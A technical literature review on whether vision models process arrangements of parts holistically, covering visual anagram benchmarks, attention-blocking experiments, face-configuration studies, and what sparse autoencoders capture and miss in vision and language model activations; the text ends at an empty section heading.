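A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, represents each patch as a vector and uses attention to move information between patches. The supervised ViT-B/16 was trained on category labels, while SigLIP was trained to match images with captions. The two have the same basic architecture and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, yet SigLIP solves more than three times as many anagram pairs. A high ImageNet score is therefore weak evidence of how a network uses arrangement.

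The supervised ViT is still somewhat sensitive to arrangement. It solved 17 pairs, whereas guessing would solve about one. If errors on the two images of a pair were independent, its score would mean it named about 49% of the single images correctly, compared with about 88% for SigLIP. Even ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, solved 12 pairs.

Doshi and colleagues measured a human baseline in a small laboratory experiment. People saw each of the 144 images for 750 milliseconds, then half a second of visual noise, and picked one of nine icons. The researchers plot the human score only as a line in a chart, without giving the number, and describe the best models as approaching it.

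The scores do not depend much on the particular 72 pairs. On a set of 1,440 new pairs, the 86 models' scores correlated at 0.99 with their original ones. The Configural Shape Score also differs from shape bias, an older measure that uses images such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin and records whether the model classifies them by shape or by texture. A model's shape bias rises if it gets better at using shape, but also if it only gets worse at using texture. Three training methods that raise shape bias had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score.

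Doshi and colleagues attribute high scores mainly to training objectives that link local views to global ones. DINOv2, for example, trains one copy of a network, given small crops of an image, to match the output of another copy given larger crops. Training on captions, as in SigLIP, may work similarly because captions describe the whole image. Comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of the objective, since SigLIP and the supervised ViT also learned from different images. The supervised ViT's architecture can also score much higher than 23.61% with a different method of encoding position.

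### Sensitivity to arrangement without interaction

A classifier might score each piece for each animal, such as "wolf" or "elephant", and add up the 16 scores for each animal regardless of where the pieces lie. Both images of a pair contain the same pieces, so they get the same totals and the same answer. The classifier can be right about at most one image, so its Configural Shape Score is 0. Letting pieces interact does not help if their positions still have no effect. For example, a bonus for having both an ear and a trunk anywhere in the image would apply equally to both images.

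However, a classifier that only adds could still pass if it has a separate score for each piece at each place. In a simpler case with two pieces, X and Y, and two places, the classifier adds 1 if X is on the left and subtracts 1 if X is on the right. A positive total means "wolf" and a negative total means "elephant".

| | X on the right | Y on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **X on the left** | 0 | 1 |
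| **Y on the left** | −1 | 0 |

This classifier distinguishes XY from YX perfectly. Its interaction contrast is 0 − 1 − (−1) + 0 = 0, because the left and right pieces contribute separately. A high Configural Shape Score therefore shows that a model is sensitive to arrangement, but not that it computes an interaction between pieces.

An anagram pair supplies only two of the four cells, XY and YX. A researcher could fill in the other two by joining the top half of the wolf image to the bottom half of the elephant image, and the other way round, as Young and colleagues did with halves of faces. Comparing the model's "wolf" score on all four images would then give the contrast between the two halves.

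The best models are still unlikely to rely on a fixed table of scores for each piece at each position. Such a table would work badly on ordinary photographs, where the same animal appears in different places and at different sizes, but SigLIP classifies about three quarters of these photographs correctly.

The experiments with position encodings also count against it. A standard ViT adds a learned vector to each patch to mark its absolute position. Relative encodings instead make the attention between two patches depend on the offset between them. Doshi and colleagues compared supervised ViT-B/16 models with different encodings:

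| Position encoding | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|
| Absolute | 23.61% |
| Relative embeddings | 38.89% |
| Rotary (RoPE) | 51.38% |
| Rotary and absolute | 51.38% |
| Mixed rotary | 48.61% |
| Mixed rotary and absolute | 52.77% |

The rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on their position, so the comparison reflects the offset between patches. Used alone, it adds no position label to individual patches, and position enters only when pairs of patches are compared. The score more than doubled with this encoding alone, and adding absolute positions back made no difference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high score mostly reflects a table of absolute positions. It does not prove an interaction, because a network can still infer where a patch is from other clues, such as missing neighbours at the edge of the image.

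### Clues at the seams

A model might also solve anagrams locally, by exploiting the borders where pieces meet. Rearranging the pieces creates new borders, and a bit of outline that crosses one could be enough to identify the animal. Doshi and colleagues call this "border hacking" and use BagNets as a control. These are convolutional networks whose units respond to square patches at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A piece is 64 pixels wide, so even the largest patch covers only part of one piece or the area around a border.

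BagNets classify ordinary photographs reasonably well, but they solved only one to four anagram pairs, so seams on this scale are not enough to solve the test. The control also helps rule out two small flaws in the test. The researchers crop the images from 256 to 224 pixels across, trimming 16 pixels from each edge, so a piece that moves from the middle to the border loses some of its content. They also mention rotating the pieces, although their formula only moves them. Either cropping or rotation could help a local strategy, but the BagNets barely benefited.

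BagNets combine local evidence regardless of where in the image it came from. Their failure does not show whether a network could succeed by weighting local evidence by location and then adding it up.

### Blocking attention in DINOv2

In a vision transformer, patches can exchange information only through attention, so the exchange is easy to block. Doshi and colleagues blocked part of it in DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. In one condition, each patch could receive information only from patches within one or two steps, counted horizontally and vertically, and in the other, only from patches farther away. They applied the restriction to one layer at a time and did not restrict the class token, an extra vector that collects information from all the patches for the final answer.

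Restricting attention in the middle layers to nearby patches sharply changed the class token and lowered the Configural Shape Score, while restricting it to distant patches had little or no effect. The early and late layers were less sensitive, which produces a U-shaped curve across the network. The supervised ViT-B/16, which had a lower score, also depended less on long-range attention.

Away from the edges, only 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, including the patch itself, so the near-only condition blocks attention to 243 patches and the far-only condition blocks attention to 13. Some of the difference between the conditions could come from the number of blocked patches rather than their distance. A fairer comparison would let each patch attend to 13 randomly chosen distant patches. The imbalance does not explain the U shape, though, because each condition blocks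 the same number of patches at every depth.

Blocking a single layer may have too little effect to measure in larger versions of DINOv2. Doshi and colleagues therefore also blocked long-range attention in all layers before a chosen point, or in all layers after it, and compared the final class token with the original. The middle layers again contributed most in all four sizes of DINOv2.

These experiments give some evidence that the network computes more than a sum over pieces and places. When exchange between distant patches was blocked, the class token could still read every patch, along with any information about the patch's position, so it could still have added up a score for each patch at its place. The damage from blocking suggests that patches have to change in response to one another before the class token reads them. Measuring the interaction contrast is still needed to find out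 whether those changes amount to more than adding one patch's information to another's.

### From pieces to animals across the layers

To find out when arrangement comes to matter, Doshi and colleagues compared representations of three kinds of image pair, with 60 pairs of each kind:

- the same pieces showing different animals
- different pieces showing different animals
- different pieces showing the same animal

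They measured how similar the two representations in each pair were at every layer. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, a large caption-trained transformer with a Configural Shape Score of 77.78%, images with the same pieces were the most similar. Just past the middle, showing the same animal began to increase similarity. By the last layers, sharing pieces no longer made images of different animals more similar. In ResNet-50, images with the same pieces remained the most similar throughout.

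The same pattern held across the 86 models. At the last layer, the Configural Shape Score correlated at −0.70 with the influence of shared pieces and at 0.80 with the influence of a shared category. The pattern also held among DINOv2 models, which are trained without category labels.

The choice of layer therefore matters a lot for a sparse dictionary. Near the output of a model like EVA-CLIP, a single "wolf" feature might be enough to represent the result of the arrangement. In the middle layers, where the change takes place, a dictionary may have to represent pieces whose meaning depends on their surroundings. This is one reason dictionaries trained on DINOv2 are a useful test case.

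### Separating position from content

A follow-up method, in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), splits the activation vector of each patch into three terms:

activation = overall mean + position effect + content

The position effect is the average activation at that position over many images, minus the overall mean. Content is what remains. The study applied this to a supervised ViT-B/16 and a version of DINOv2-B/14, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

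In DINOv2, the position effects kept the layout of the image at every layer. When plotted in three dimensions, they formed a nearly flat sheet on which neighbouring patches stayed neighbours. In the supervised ViT, the sheet collapsed almost to a line by layer 5. A linear readout could also recover a patch's position more accurately from DINOv2 than from the ViT between layers 5 and 8, although accuracy fell to about 20% in the last layers of both models.

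Content changed more between the early and late layers of DINOv2 than between those of the supervised ViT. On the paper's interpretation, DINOv2 gradually adds context, so that a patch showing an eye comes to represent an eye in a face, while the supervised ViT mostly sharpens its representation of the eye. Combining this with the anagram results, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) propose in a conference abstract, *When Models See Wholes*, that holistic perception arises when a network keeps precise positions while distant parts of the image enrich the representation of each part. They report that removing the influence of context in the middle layers makes the Configural Shape Score collapse.

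This method's content term combines what is common to all patches of an image with what depends on the image and the position together. A full analysis of variance would separate the two. If a network had an extra response to an eye in the upper left, beyond its usual responses to eyes and to that position, that response would count as content. The method therefore cannot distinguish an interaction between content and position from content alone.

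The main check on the split is weak for a related reason. A linear readout predicted position from the content term no better than chance, but subtracting the average at each position makes the content term average zero at every position, which removes most of what a linear readout could use. Position could still affect how content varies around that average.

The change in content across layers is also only correlational evidence, and other kinds of processing could produce it. The evidence that context matters comes mainly from the experiments that block attention. The same paper splits attention scores into terms for pairs of components and finds that terms involving content dominate in both models.

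### Letters in a grid

The anagram study tested models that were already trained. *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition* (Jang, Sinha and Boix, 2025) instead trained networks on tasks that required either local features or configuration. Each image contained four handwritten letters in a 5 by 5 grid. In the local task, the classes had different letters in the same layout. In the configural task, all classes used the letters L, R, N and M, but in different layouts.

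Jang and colleagues trained three feedforward and four recurrent convolutional networks on up to 20 of 24 classes and tested them on the four new ones. Each network received one example of each new class and a rotated or rescaled image from one of them. Its answer was the class whose example had the representation most similar to that of the image. With enough training classes, the networks did well on both the local and the configural task. Switching to letters not used in training lowered performance on the local task but hardly changed it on the configural task.

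Jang and colleagues also trained networks on classes that differed in both letters and layout, so that either cue was enough to tell them apart. These networks did better with layouts when tested on each cue separately. In ResNet-50, units in the early layers were more selective for letters, and units in the later layers were more selective for layouts. This resembles the shift that Doshi and colleagues found in models with high anagram scores. Recurrent connections made no noticeable difference. In a comparison of two models pretrained on ImageNet, the transformer showed a stronger preference for layouts than the convolutional network.

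The networks may have favoured layout partly because the handwriting varied from image to image while the layouts were fixed. When Jang and colleagues shifted the letters slightly at random, the networks still relied on layout, but a little less.

"Configural" has a narrower meaning here than in the anagram test. Each layout occupies a different set of cells, so a network can recognise it without registering which letter is where. The networks' success with unfamiliar letters suggests that they recognised layouts this way. In an anagram, by contrast, all 16 places are full in both images, and the images differ only in which piece is where.

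The letter task does not require an interaction either. A fixed table of places fails when the image rotates, but rotation around the image's centre doesn't change each letter's distance from that centre. A network could use each letter's distance separately and add up the results.

### Training on faces

Jang and colleagues then trained the same kinds of network to recognise people from photographs at different rotations and sizes, and tested them on computer-generated faces that differed in either features or configuration. The networks recognised faces that differed in configuration better than faces that differed in features. Networks trained on ImageNet did not show this advantage with the same faces, so something about learning to recognise people must have produced it.

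Training on varied views also mattered. In networks trained only on upright, full-size faces, the preference for configuration remained when face size changed but was no longer clear when faces were rotated. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* also reports that two face-trained networks with quite different architectures detected changes to both features and configuration. These results show that the networks are sensitive to the layout of a face. As in people, that sensitivity can come from separate contributions by each part.

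Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026), in *Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers*, directly examined how one part of a face affects the representation of another. They averaged a network's representations of upright photographs of each person, then measured how far new upright and inverted photographs lay from that average. Four face-trained networks showed an inversion effect, but three networks without face training did not.

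Saha and colleagues then changed only the nose in a photograph and tested the transformers among these networks. This change can shift the network's representation of the person directly, through the patches that show the nose, or indirectly, when attention carries information from those patches into the surrounding ones. To separate these effects, they recorded the surrounding patches once with the original nose and once with the altered one. The changes in the surrounding patches were enough by themselves to shift the represented identity in face-trained transformers, but not in object-trained ones. The effect was much smaller when the face was upside down.

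This is close to the definition of holistic processing, in which one part changes how another is seen, and here the change can be observed inside the system. The conference abstract covers only a few models and reports the direction of the effects but not their size.

It also leaves open whether the parts interact. As in the PCA model of faces, one part could change how another is represented without interacting with it. For instance, attention could simply add a fixed fraction of the nose's vector to an eye patch, whatever the eye looked like. The weaker effect in inverted faces is an interaction between the nose and the orientation of the face, not between the nose and the eye. Attention weights normally depend on the contents of both patches, so the effect is unlikely to be exactly additive, but it could be close. Researchers could measure how far it departs from additivity by repeating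 the experiment with two noses and two pairs of eyes.

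## What sparse autoencoders find in vision models

Sparse autoencoders for vision transformers usually encode each patch's activation vector separately. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, trains its SAE on activation vectors from randomly sampled patches. A latent can therefore represent a relation between distant parts of an image only if the network has already combined information about those parts in a single vector.

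Averaging the latents over an image's patches loses even more information. Suppose an image has two patches, X on the left and Y on the right, and the dictionary has latents for "X", "Y", "left" and "right". The left patch activates "X" and "left", and the right patch "Y" and "right". If X and Y swap places, the left patch activates "Y" and "left", and the right patch "X" and "right". The patch-by-patch codes differ, but the average is one half for all four latents in both images. The averages differ only if some latent responds to a combination, such as "X on the left" or "X with Y beside it".

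Similarly, DINOv2-B/14 solved most of the visual anagram pairs of Doshi and colleagues, so at least some of its activations must depend on the arrangement of the image parts. Its dictionary is therefore a good place to look for latents that also depend on arrangement.

### Responses to an object elsewhere in the image

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dictionary of 32,000 latents trained on a version of DINOv2-B, using 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. Each image supplies 261 vectors: 256 for patches, one for the class token, and four "registers", which are extra vectors that belong to no particular patch. With about eight active latents per vector, the reconstruction explained more than 88% of the variance.

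Fel and colleagues then ranked the latents by how much each contributed to a linear classifier for ImageNet categories. For several categories, including rabbit, fox and cat, the top three included an "elsewhere" latent, which was active across the background but not on the animal. These latents become inactive when the animal is removed, so they do not simply detect background. The researchers also masked random parts of the images, with 8,000 runs for each explanation, and found that the animal had the largest influence on the latent.

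An elsewhere latent thus represents something like "there is a rabbit in this image, but not in this patch". Let A mean that another patch shows the rabbit, and B mean that this patch shows it. If the latent is active only when A is true and B is false, its interaction contrast is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1.

The network may not have computed that interaction. Attention must have carried information about the rabbit into the background patches, but the SAE's encoder could have created the "not here" condition as a spurious conjunction. In either case, the latent as described indicates only that the rabbit is somewhere else, not how far away or on which side.

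Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, also found latents that responded at different patches from the ones that caused the response. They studied CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions, and traced each latent's activation back through the network to the patches that caused it. To check the tracing, they added patches to a blank image in order of traced influence. This restored the activation better than starting with the patches where the latent was most active.

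Han and colleagues examined the first 100 latents at each layer by hand. Some latents were active at one position in response to something at another. Before layer 9, these were few and active only on the class token. At layer 22, they made up about 14% of the latents examined, and some of them seem to be conjunction features. A "despair" latent responds only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face, and a "roaring face" latent responds only when eyes and a nose appear with an open mouth.

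These examples are hand-picked, and tracing cannot establish that a latent requires the combination. Tracing divides responsibility for the latent's activation among the patches, so the pills and the face would both receive a share even if the latent just added them up. Testing the latent on images with only the pills and only the face would settle this. Testing the "roaring face" latent on a face with its parts in the wrong places, like those Tanaka and Farah showed their students, would show whether it depends on the arrangement or only on the parts.

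### Boundaries and positions

For a classifier that divides an image into regions, the 50 most important latents in the DINOv2 dictionary all respond along the outlines of objects. A boundary is a relation between two neighbouring regions, though a very local one. A latent for "object on the left, background on the right" can detect it without an interaction, by subtracting one side from the other. A latent that responds to a difference between the sides, whichever side the object is on, would compute an XOR. Fel and colleagues identified the boundary latents by where they were active, which does not show which of these two computations they perform.

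One group of the latents most useful for estimating depth responds to perspective cues such as converging lines. This group comes closer to detecting an arrangement, since lines converge only relative to each other. Fel and colleagues found it by filtering images to remove or preserve particular depth cues, such as shadows or fine texture, and seeing which latents changed together, but they did not rearrange the lines.

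The dictionary also encodes some information about position. Three latents are weakly active throughout the dataset and indicate whether a patch is towards the left, the right or the bottom. Others respond only within a narrow part of the grid. Together, the patch codes can therefore preserve a coarse layout. For example, "ear" and "left" can be active on the same patch, even if no latent represents how the ear relates to the rest of the animal.

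Hundreds of latents are active only on the registers. They represent properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style, that do not depend on how its objects are arranged.

### Sums of mixtures

Fel and colleagues doubt that a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular directions correctly describes DINOv2. Many of their dictionary directions cluster together, and some form opposite pairs, such as "white shirt" and "black shirt". Within one image, the patch vectors lie close to a smooth, low-dimensional surface, even after position is removed.

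They propose instead that activations are sums of mixtures of "archetypes", which are reference points in activation space. A patch might be mostly "rabbit" among the animals, mostly "brown" among the colours and mostly "fluffy" among the textures. In symbols,

x = Σ_g Σ_j w_gj a_gj, where w_gj ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_gj = 1 for each active group g.

The vectors a_gj are the archetypes in group g. An SAE can increase one latent without changing the others, but here the weights in a group must total 1, so more of one archetype means less of another. The idea comes partly from attention, where each head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that total 1, and the layer adds up the heads' outputs.

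Fel and colleagues stress that the evidence is preliminary. A straight line between two patch vectors soon leads away from real activations, while a path through neighbouring vectors stays close to them. The archetypes also form groups whose members tend to be active together. Ten archetypes per image reconstructed the patches with less error than the SAE did, but this comparison favours the archetypes because they are chosen separately for each image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images.

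Even if the proposal is right, it does not add a representation of relations. Contributions from different groups still add, so "rabbit" and "brown" do not interact. Archetypes within a group interact because they compete for weight. Suppose a group has a background archetype o, which is always present, and archetypes p and q for two parts, with equal weight on whichever are present. The vectors for neither part, p alone, q alone and both parts are o, (o + p)/2, (o + q)/2 and (o + p + q)/3. Their interaction contrast, o/3 − p/6 − q/6, is nonzero but only redistributes weight among the same three archetypes. A relation between p and q would still need its own archetype, just as an SAE needs a conjunction feature.

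The proposal also implies that one layer's activations are not enough to identify the groups, because different groups can produce the same activations. Adding every point of a horizontal line segment to every point of a vertical one gives a square, but so does adding two squares half as wide in the same way. Fel and colleagues conclude that researchers would need the attention weights and earlier layers to find out which decomposition the network used.

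### Linking the codes of neighbouring patches

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that shuffling the patches of every image before training would leave an ordinary SAE's loss unchanged. They argue that this amounts to assuming that neighbouring patches select their latents independently. They show that DINOv2's activations violate this assumption, since a patch's true neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of patches drawn at random from the same image. They attribute fragmented features partly to the assumption. For example, the latent for "grass" may fail to activate on some patches in the middle of a lawn, where other latents activate instead.

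Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits the code of each patch i into a smooth part sᵢ and a local part rᵢ. It adds a penalty for neighbouring patches i and j whose main terms are

(μ/2) Σ wᵢⱼ (‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² − ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²)

with μ setting the strength of the penalty and wᵢⱼ the strength of the link between the two patches. The penalty is lower when the smooth parts agree and when the local parts differ. A further term stops the local parts from growing without limit. The encoder estimates a patch's smooth code from its neighbours alone, using attention, and then uses the local code to explain what is left over.

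Mencattini and colleagues first tested Spatial-SAE on synthetic data with known features. They compared it with ordinary SAEs in 300 matched runs for each of four ways of enforcing sparsity. Spatial-SAE recovered the true features better in 96% of the comparisons on average. With two of the four sparsity methods, it was better at recovering features in every comparison but always worse at reconstruction. With a third, JumpReLU, it was almost always better at both. The data had the mixture of smooth regions and small local details that Spatial-SAE is designed for, though the researchers did not generate them from its exact assumptions.

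On DINOv2, Mencattini and colleagues measured how well the best latent for each labelled class picked out its patches, as a percentage of the score of a linear probe (a classifier trained directly on the activations). This rose from 57.5% to 65.4% for the version that keeps a fixed number of the largest latents. A measure of whether codes are more alike within a region than across its border rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Reconstruction got worse, especially for fine spatial detail. The ordinary SAE's explained variance was higher by 0.11 for the coarsest patterns and by 0.37 for the finest. Mencattini and colleagues consider this trade-off reasonable because most concepts cover whole regions. The loss may matter more for arrangements, since fine detail includes outlines and small parts.

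Spatial-SAE's penalty is also poorly suited to finding configural computation, because it compares a latent on one patch only with the same latent on the next patch. This can help a "grass" latent stay active across a lawn, but no term in the penalty relates an "eye" latent to a "nose" latent. The encoder reads several neighbouring patches at once, so it could in principle respond to a combination of them. As with the elsewhere latents, though, it would be unclear whether the network or the SAE had combined the parts.

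### Looking for a latent for "near"

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, searched directly for a relation. Zhou examined why vision-language models, which answer questions about images, raise false alarms about construction workers being struck by excavators. Zhou made 355 pairs of images by removing all the workers from a photograph and pasting the same worker back in, once near the excavator and once far from it. The scene, the excavator and the worker's appearance stayed the same, and the worker stood on roughly the same band of ground in both images.

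Zhou trained SAEs at five places in one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 50,000 images. For each property, Zhou then selected the single latent that best tracked it and scored that latent on images not used in the selection. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random image with the property ranks above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Property | Part of the model | Best single latent |
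|---|---|---|
| Worker present | Link between vision and language | 0.857 |
| Excavator present | Vision layer 27 | 0.826 |
| Worker near excavator | Language layer 21 | 0.548 |

A linear probe at language layer 21 distinguished workers near an excavator from workers far from it with a score of 0.824. Zhou concludes that the model encodes this relation across many latents rather than in one identifiable feature. Anyone who checked only the list of latents would find latents for the worker and the excavator, and could wrongly infer that the model had no information about the distance between them.

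The probe and the latent are not quite comparable, because the probe can combine all the dimensions of the activation and was trained on the relation, whereas the latent is a single unit trained for reconstruction. A probe trained on all the latents together would show whether the SAE had spread the relation over many of them or lost it. The object scores are also not directly comparable with the relation score. Every image in the pairs contains an excavator, so the excavator score must come from other photographs, which differ in many more ways than a near and a far image of the same scene.

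The probe averages activations over all positions, so it can detect the relation only if individual vectors encode the relation itself or some trace of the worker's position. Its score never exceeded about 0.70 in the vision layers and peaked in the language layers. Zhou put both images of each pair in either the training set or the test set, so the probe could not succeed by memorizing a scene. It might still rely on the worker's position alone. If excavators usually stand near the middle of a photograph, workers far from them will usually be near the edge.

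Zhou also tested the probes on unedited photographs, 70 in which a worker stood within the excavator's operating radius and 70 in which both were present but the worker was safe. The worker and excavator probes still detected their objects in 96.4% and 100% of the images, but the relation probe scored only 0.521. Part of the drop may come from a change of definition, because people labelled these photographs by judging the real operating radius rather than distance in the picture. Even so, the probe's success on the edited pairs does not show that the model has a general representation of "near".

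The controls also show that the relation had little effect on the answers. Qwen reported a hazard in 85% of the near images, 76% of the far ones, and 11% of the same scenes without a worker. Adding a distant worker raised its hazard score by 1.48, and moving the worker close raised it by another 0.62. The other model, InternVL3.5-8B, reported a hazard in every near and far image.

Zhou attributes the larger increase to the worker and excavator appearing together. These three images only partly support that claim of an interaction, because they do not show the effect of adding the worker without the excavator. In a separate set of ordinary photographs, Qwen reported a hazard in 2% of those with only a worker and 34% of those with only an excavator. Workers alone are therefore unlikely to trigger a hazard report, although the photographs came from different collections.

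### Faces as single vectors

Face recognition models avoid the problem of separate patches because they compress the whole face into one vector, called a template. The template should reflect any combination of features that the model uses to recognise people.

*FaceMINT* trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on the templates of two such models, AdaFace and SwinFace. It sampled 200 latents from each SAE and looked for a common theme in the photographs that activated each latent most. Most of its examples are attributes, such as eyeglasses, baseball caps and infants. The example closest to a facial proportion is "large forehead", but only 17% of 89 survey participants independently saw that theme in the images, compared with 98% for "infants".

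Some latents do combine attributes. One responds most strongly to older men with beards. The images that activated it least included older men without beards and bearded men who were not old, and editing out the beards reduced its activation from 1.67 to 0. These results fit an AND of age and beard, but they are not conclusive, because a sparse latent is inactive on most images and the least activating images are only a sample of those. The SAE's encoder could also have created the AND from separate directions for age and beard.

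Rot and colleagues argue that their latents are well separated because editing one attribute changed the average number of active latents by no more than two. But that number can stay the same when many latents switch on and others switch off, and some of their SAEs fix it by design. The average cosine similarity between the original and edited templates ranged from 0.58 to 0.88, where 1 means the vectors point the same way, so some edits changed the template considerably.

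In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues extended the approach to four face recognition models. They searched for latents by text description and found matches for several, including "bald", "smiling", "sunglasses" and "singing". They then shifted templates along each latent's direction and checked whether the model still matched two photographs of the same person. Even with the most disruptive direction, the share of missed matches rose by at most half a percentage point, from a starting level between 0.20% and 0.33%.

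Geometry accounts for much of this result, so it may not mean that identity is independent of any single latent. The templates and the push both had length 1. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the original, well above the 0.25 threshold that Rot and colleagues give for AdaFace to accept two photographs as the same person. A push in most directions would therefore preserve the match, and a comparison with random directions would show whether the latents behave differently.

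### Testing a dictionary with composites and anagrams

A brief search found no study that trained an SAE on a vision model and then showed the model composite faces, part-whole stimuli or visual anagrams. DINOv2 would be a natural place to start, since it already has a large dictionary and anagram scores. Researchers could replace its activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure the Configural Shape Score again. If the score fell sharply, the dictionary would have lost information about the arrangement of parts. If the score stayed about the same, they could look for the latents responsible by comparing activations between the two images in an anagram pair, then measure the interaction contrast with composites of the images' halves.

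With face templates, an experimenter could run a version of the composite task. They would keep the top half of a face fixed, change the bottom half, and record which latents change with the halves aligned and misaligned. A latent that depends only on the bottom half should respond to this change in both conditions. A latent that encodes how the halves fit together should respond mainly when they are aligned, and less when the whole picture is upside down.

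## What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

If an SAE's reconstruction loses the arrangement of the parts, any information the activation contained about that arrangement must be in the reconstruction error. Researchers have mostly studied this error in language models, where some call it "dark matter".

### Splitting the error in two

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error e = x − x̂ a linear map can predict from the activation x. They fitted the matrix B and offset c that bring Bx + c as close as possible to e in squared distance, and then split the error:

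linear error = Bx + c

nonlinear error = e − (Bx + c)

A feature that the dictionary lacks should mostly end up in the linear error. If the feature has its own direction and no latent covers it, the error is the activation's component along that direction, which a linear map can compute from the activation x. Errors on features the dictionary has are harder to predict because they depend on the encoder's thresholds. Suppose x is a single number, equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. One latent reproduces 2 and 3 correctly, but its threshold is too high for 1. The error is then 1 when x is 1 and 0 otherwise, and the best-fitting line for it is 0.4 − 0.1x.

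| Activation | Reconstruction | Error | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The line accounts for about 7% of the variance in the error, so 93% of it is nonlinear.

Engels and colleagues applied the split to two of Google's Gemma 2 models and to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs released by other groups. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 or so tokens of each, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. Of the remaining activations, about 247,000 in total, they used 150,000 to fit the maps and the rest to test them. Depending on the SAE, the linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. It predicted less for wider dictionaries and for SAEs with more active latents.

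The paper's summary figure is "about half". Shi and colleagues caution that these percentages are averages over the dimensions of the activation. Every dimension counts equally, however much the error varies in it, so the average is not the share of the total error that the map predicts.

The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A linear probe accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. This is surprising because squared length is not normally a linear function of a vector, but it would follow if the error were mostly a sum of unlearned features. Suppose the error is 2a u + 3b v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors and a and b are each 0 or 1. Its squared length is 4a + 9b, which is also its dot product with the fixed vector 2u + 3v. If u and v instead overlap with a cosine of 0.1, the squared length gains an interaction term, 1.2ab.

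Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, call the average of such a cross term, before doubling, the "effective interference" between two latents. They note that its sign does not determine whether the reconstruction error rises or falls. Effective interference is also not evidence of configural computation. The vector 2a u + 3b v has an interaction contrast of zero whatever the angle between u and v, and the product of a and b comes only from squaring the vector's length.

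### Larger dictionaries

Widening a dictionary reduces the error, with diminishing returns. For SAEs with M latents at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, Shi and colleagues give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted:

unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × M^(−0.317)

This comes to about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%.

Almost all of the improvement came from a reduction in linear error. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents was fixed. Allowing more active latents reduced it. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined closely, the nonlinear error also shrank somewhat as dictionaries grew, although few SAEs were available for comparison. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as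 smaller ones.

The 18.6% floor is extrapolated beyond the largest dictionaries anyone measured. Even if the floor is real, the remaining error may contain nothing meaningful. Shi and colleagues describe a control in which Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random Gaussian noise. The error fell as width to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small. An unstructured component in the activations would therefore leave an error that hardly shrinks as the dictionary grows.

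*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) repeated the split between linear and nonlinear error with SAEs trained only on medical questions and answers. At layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, these SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same width. A linear map predicted a smaller share of their error, so what remained was more purely nonlinear. This supports the view that much of the linear error consists of features that a general-purpose dictionary has no room for.

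### What the two parts contain

Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from one Gemma SAE, which they chose because the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear error. Latents from the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability, measured by how well a language model could predict their activity from a short description. These differences are modest, and the SAE trained on the nonlinear error still captured 41% of its variance, so sparse dictionaries can represent part of that error.

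Relative to its size, neither part of the error mattered much more than the other to the model's predictions. Adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear error may have had a slight advantage.

To explain the split, Engels and colleagues model the error as the sum of features that the SAE has not learned, a dense component that no small set of directions can represent, and error that the SAE itself introduces. They suggest that the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error. They tested the method by treating an SAE's outputs as activations, so that the true features were known. They then added Gaussian noise to the input to imitate the dense component, and to the output to imitate introduced error. The estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90. However, the method did not work as expected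 on sums of random vectors, and an SAE's real errors may be very different from Gaussian noise.

A slower, more thorough search for the best latents reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Poor latent selection by the encoder is therefore unlikely to be the main source of that error. SAE outputs from earlier parts of the network predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error.

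Two papers from 2025 train additional SAEs on the reconstruction error. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* trains a second SAE on what the first one misses in a specialised domain, and *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* trains a sequence of SAEs, each on the error left by the one before. Either method could pick up a conjunction feature that the first SAE missed.

### Whether the errors are unusually harmful

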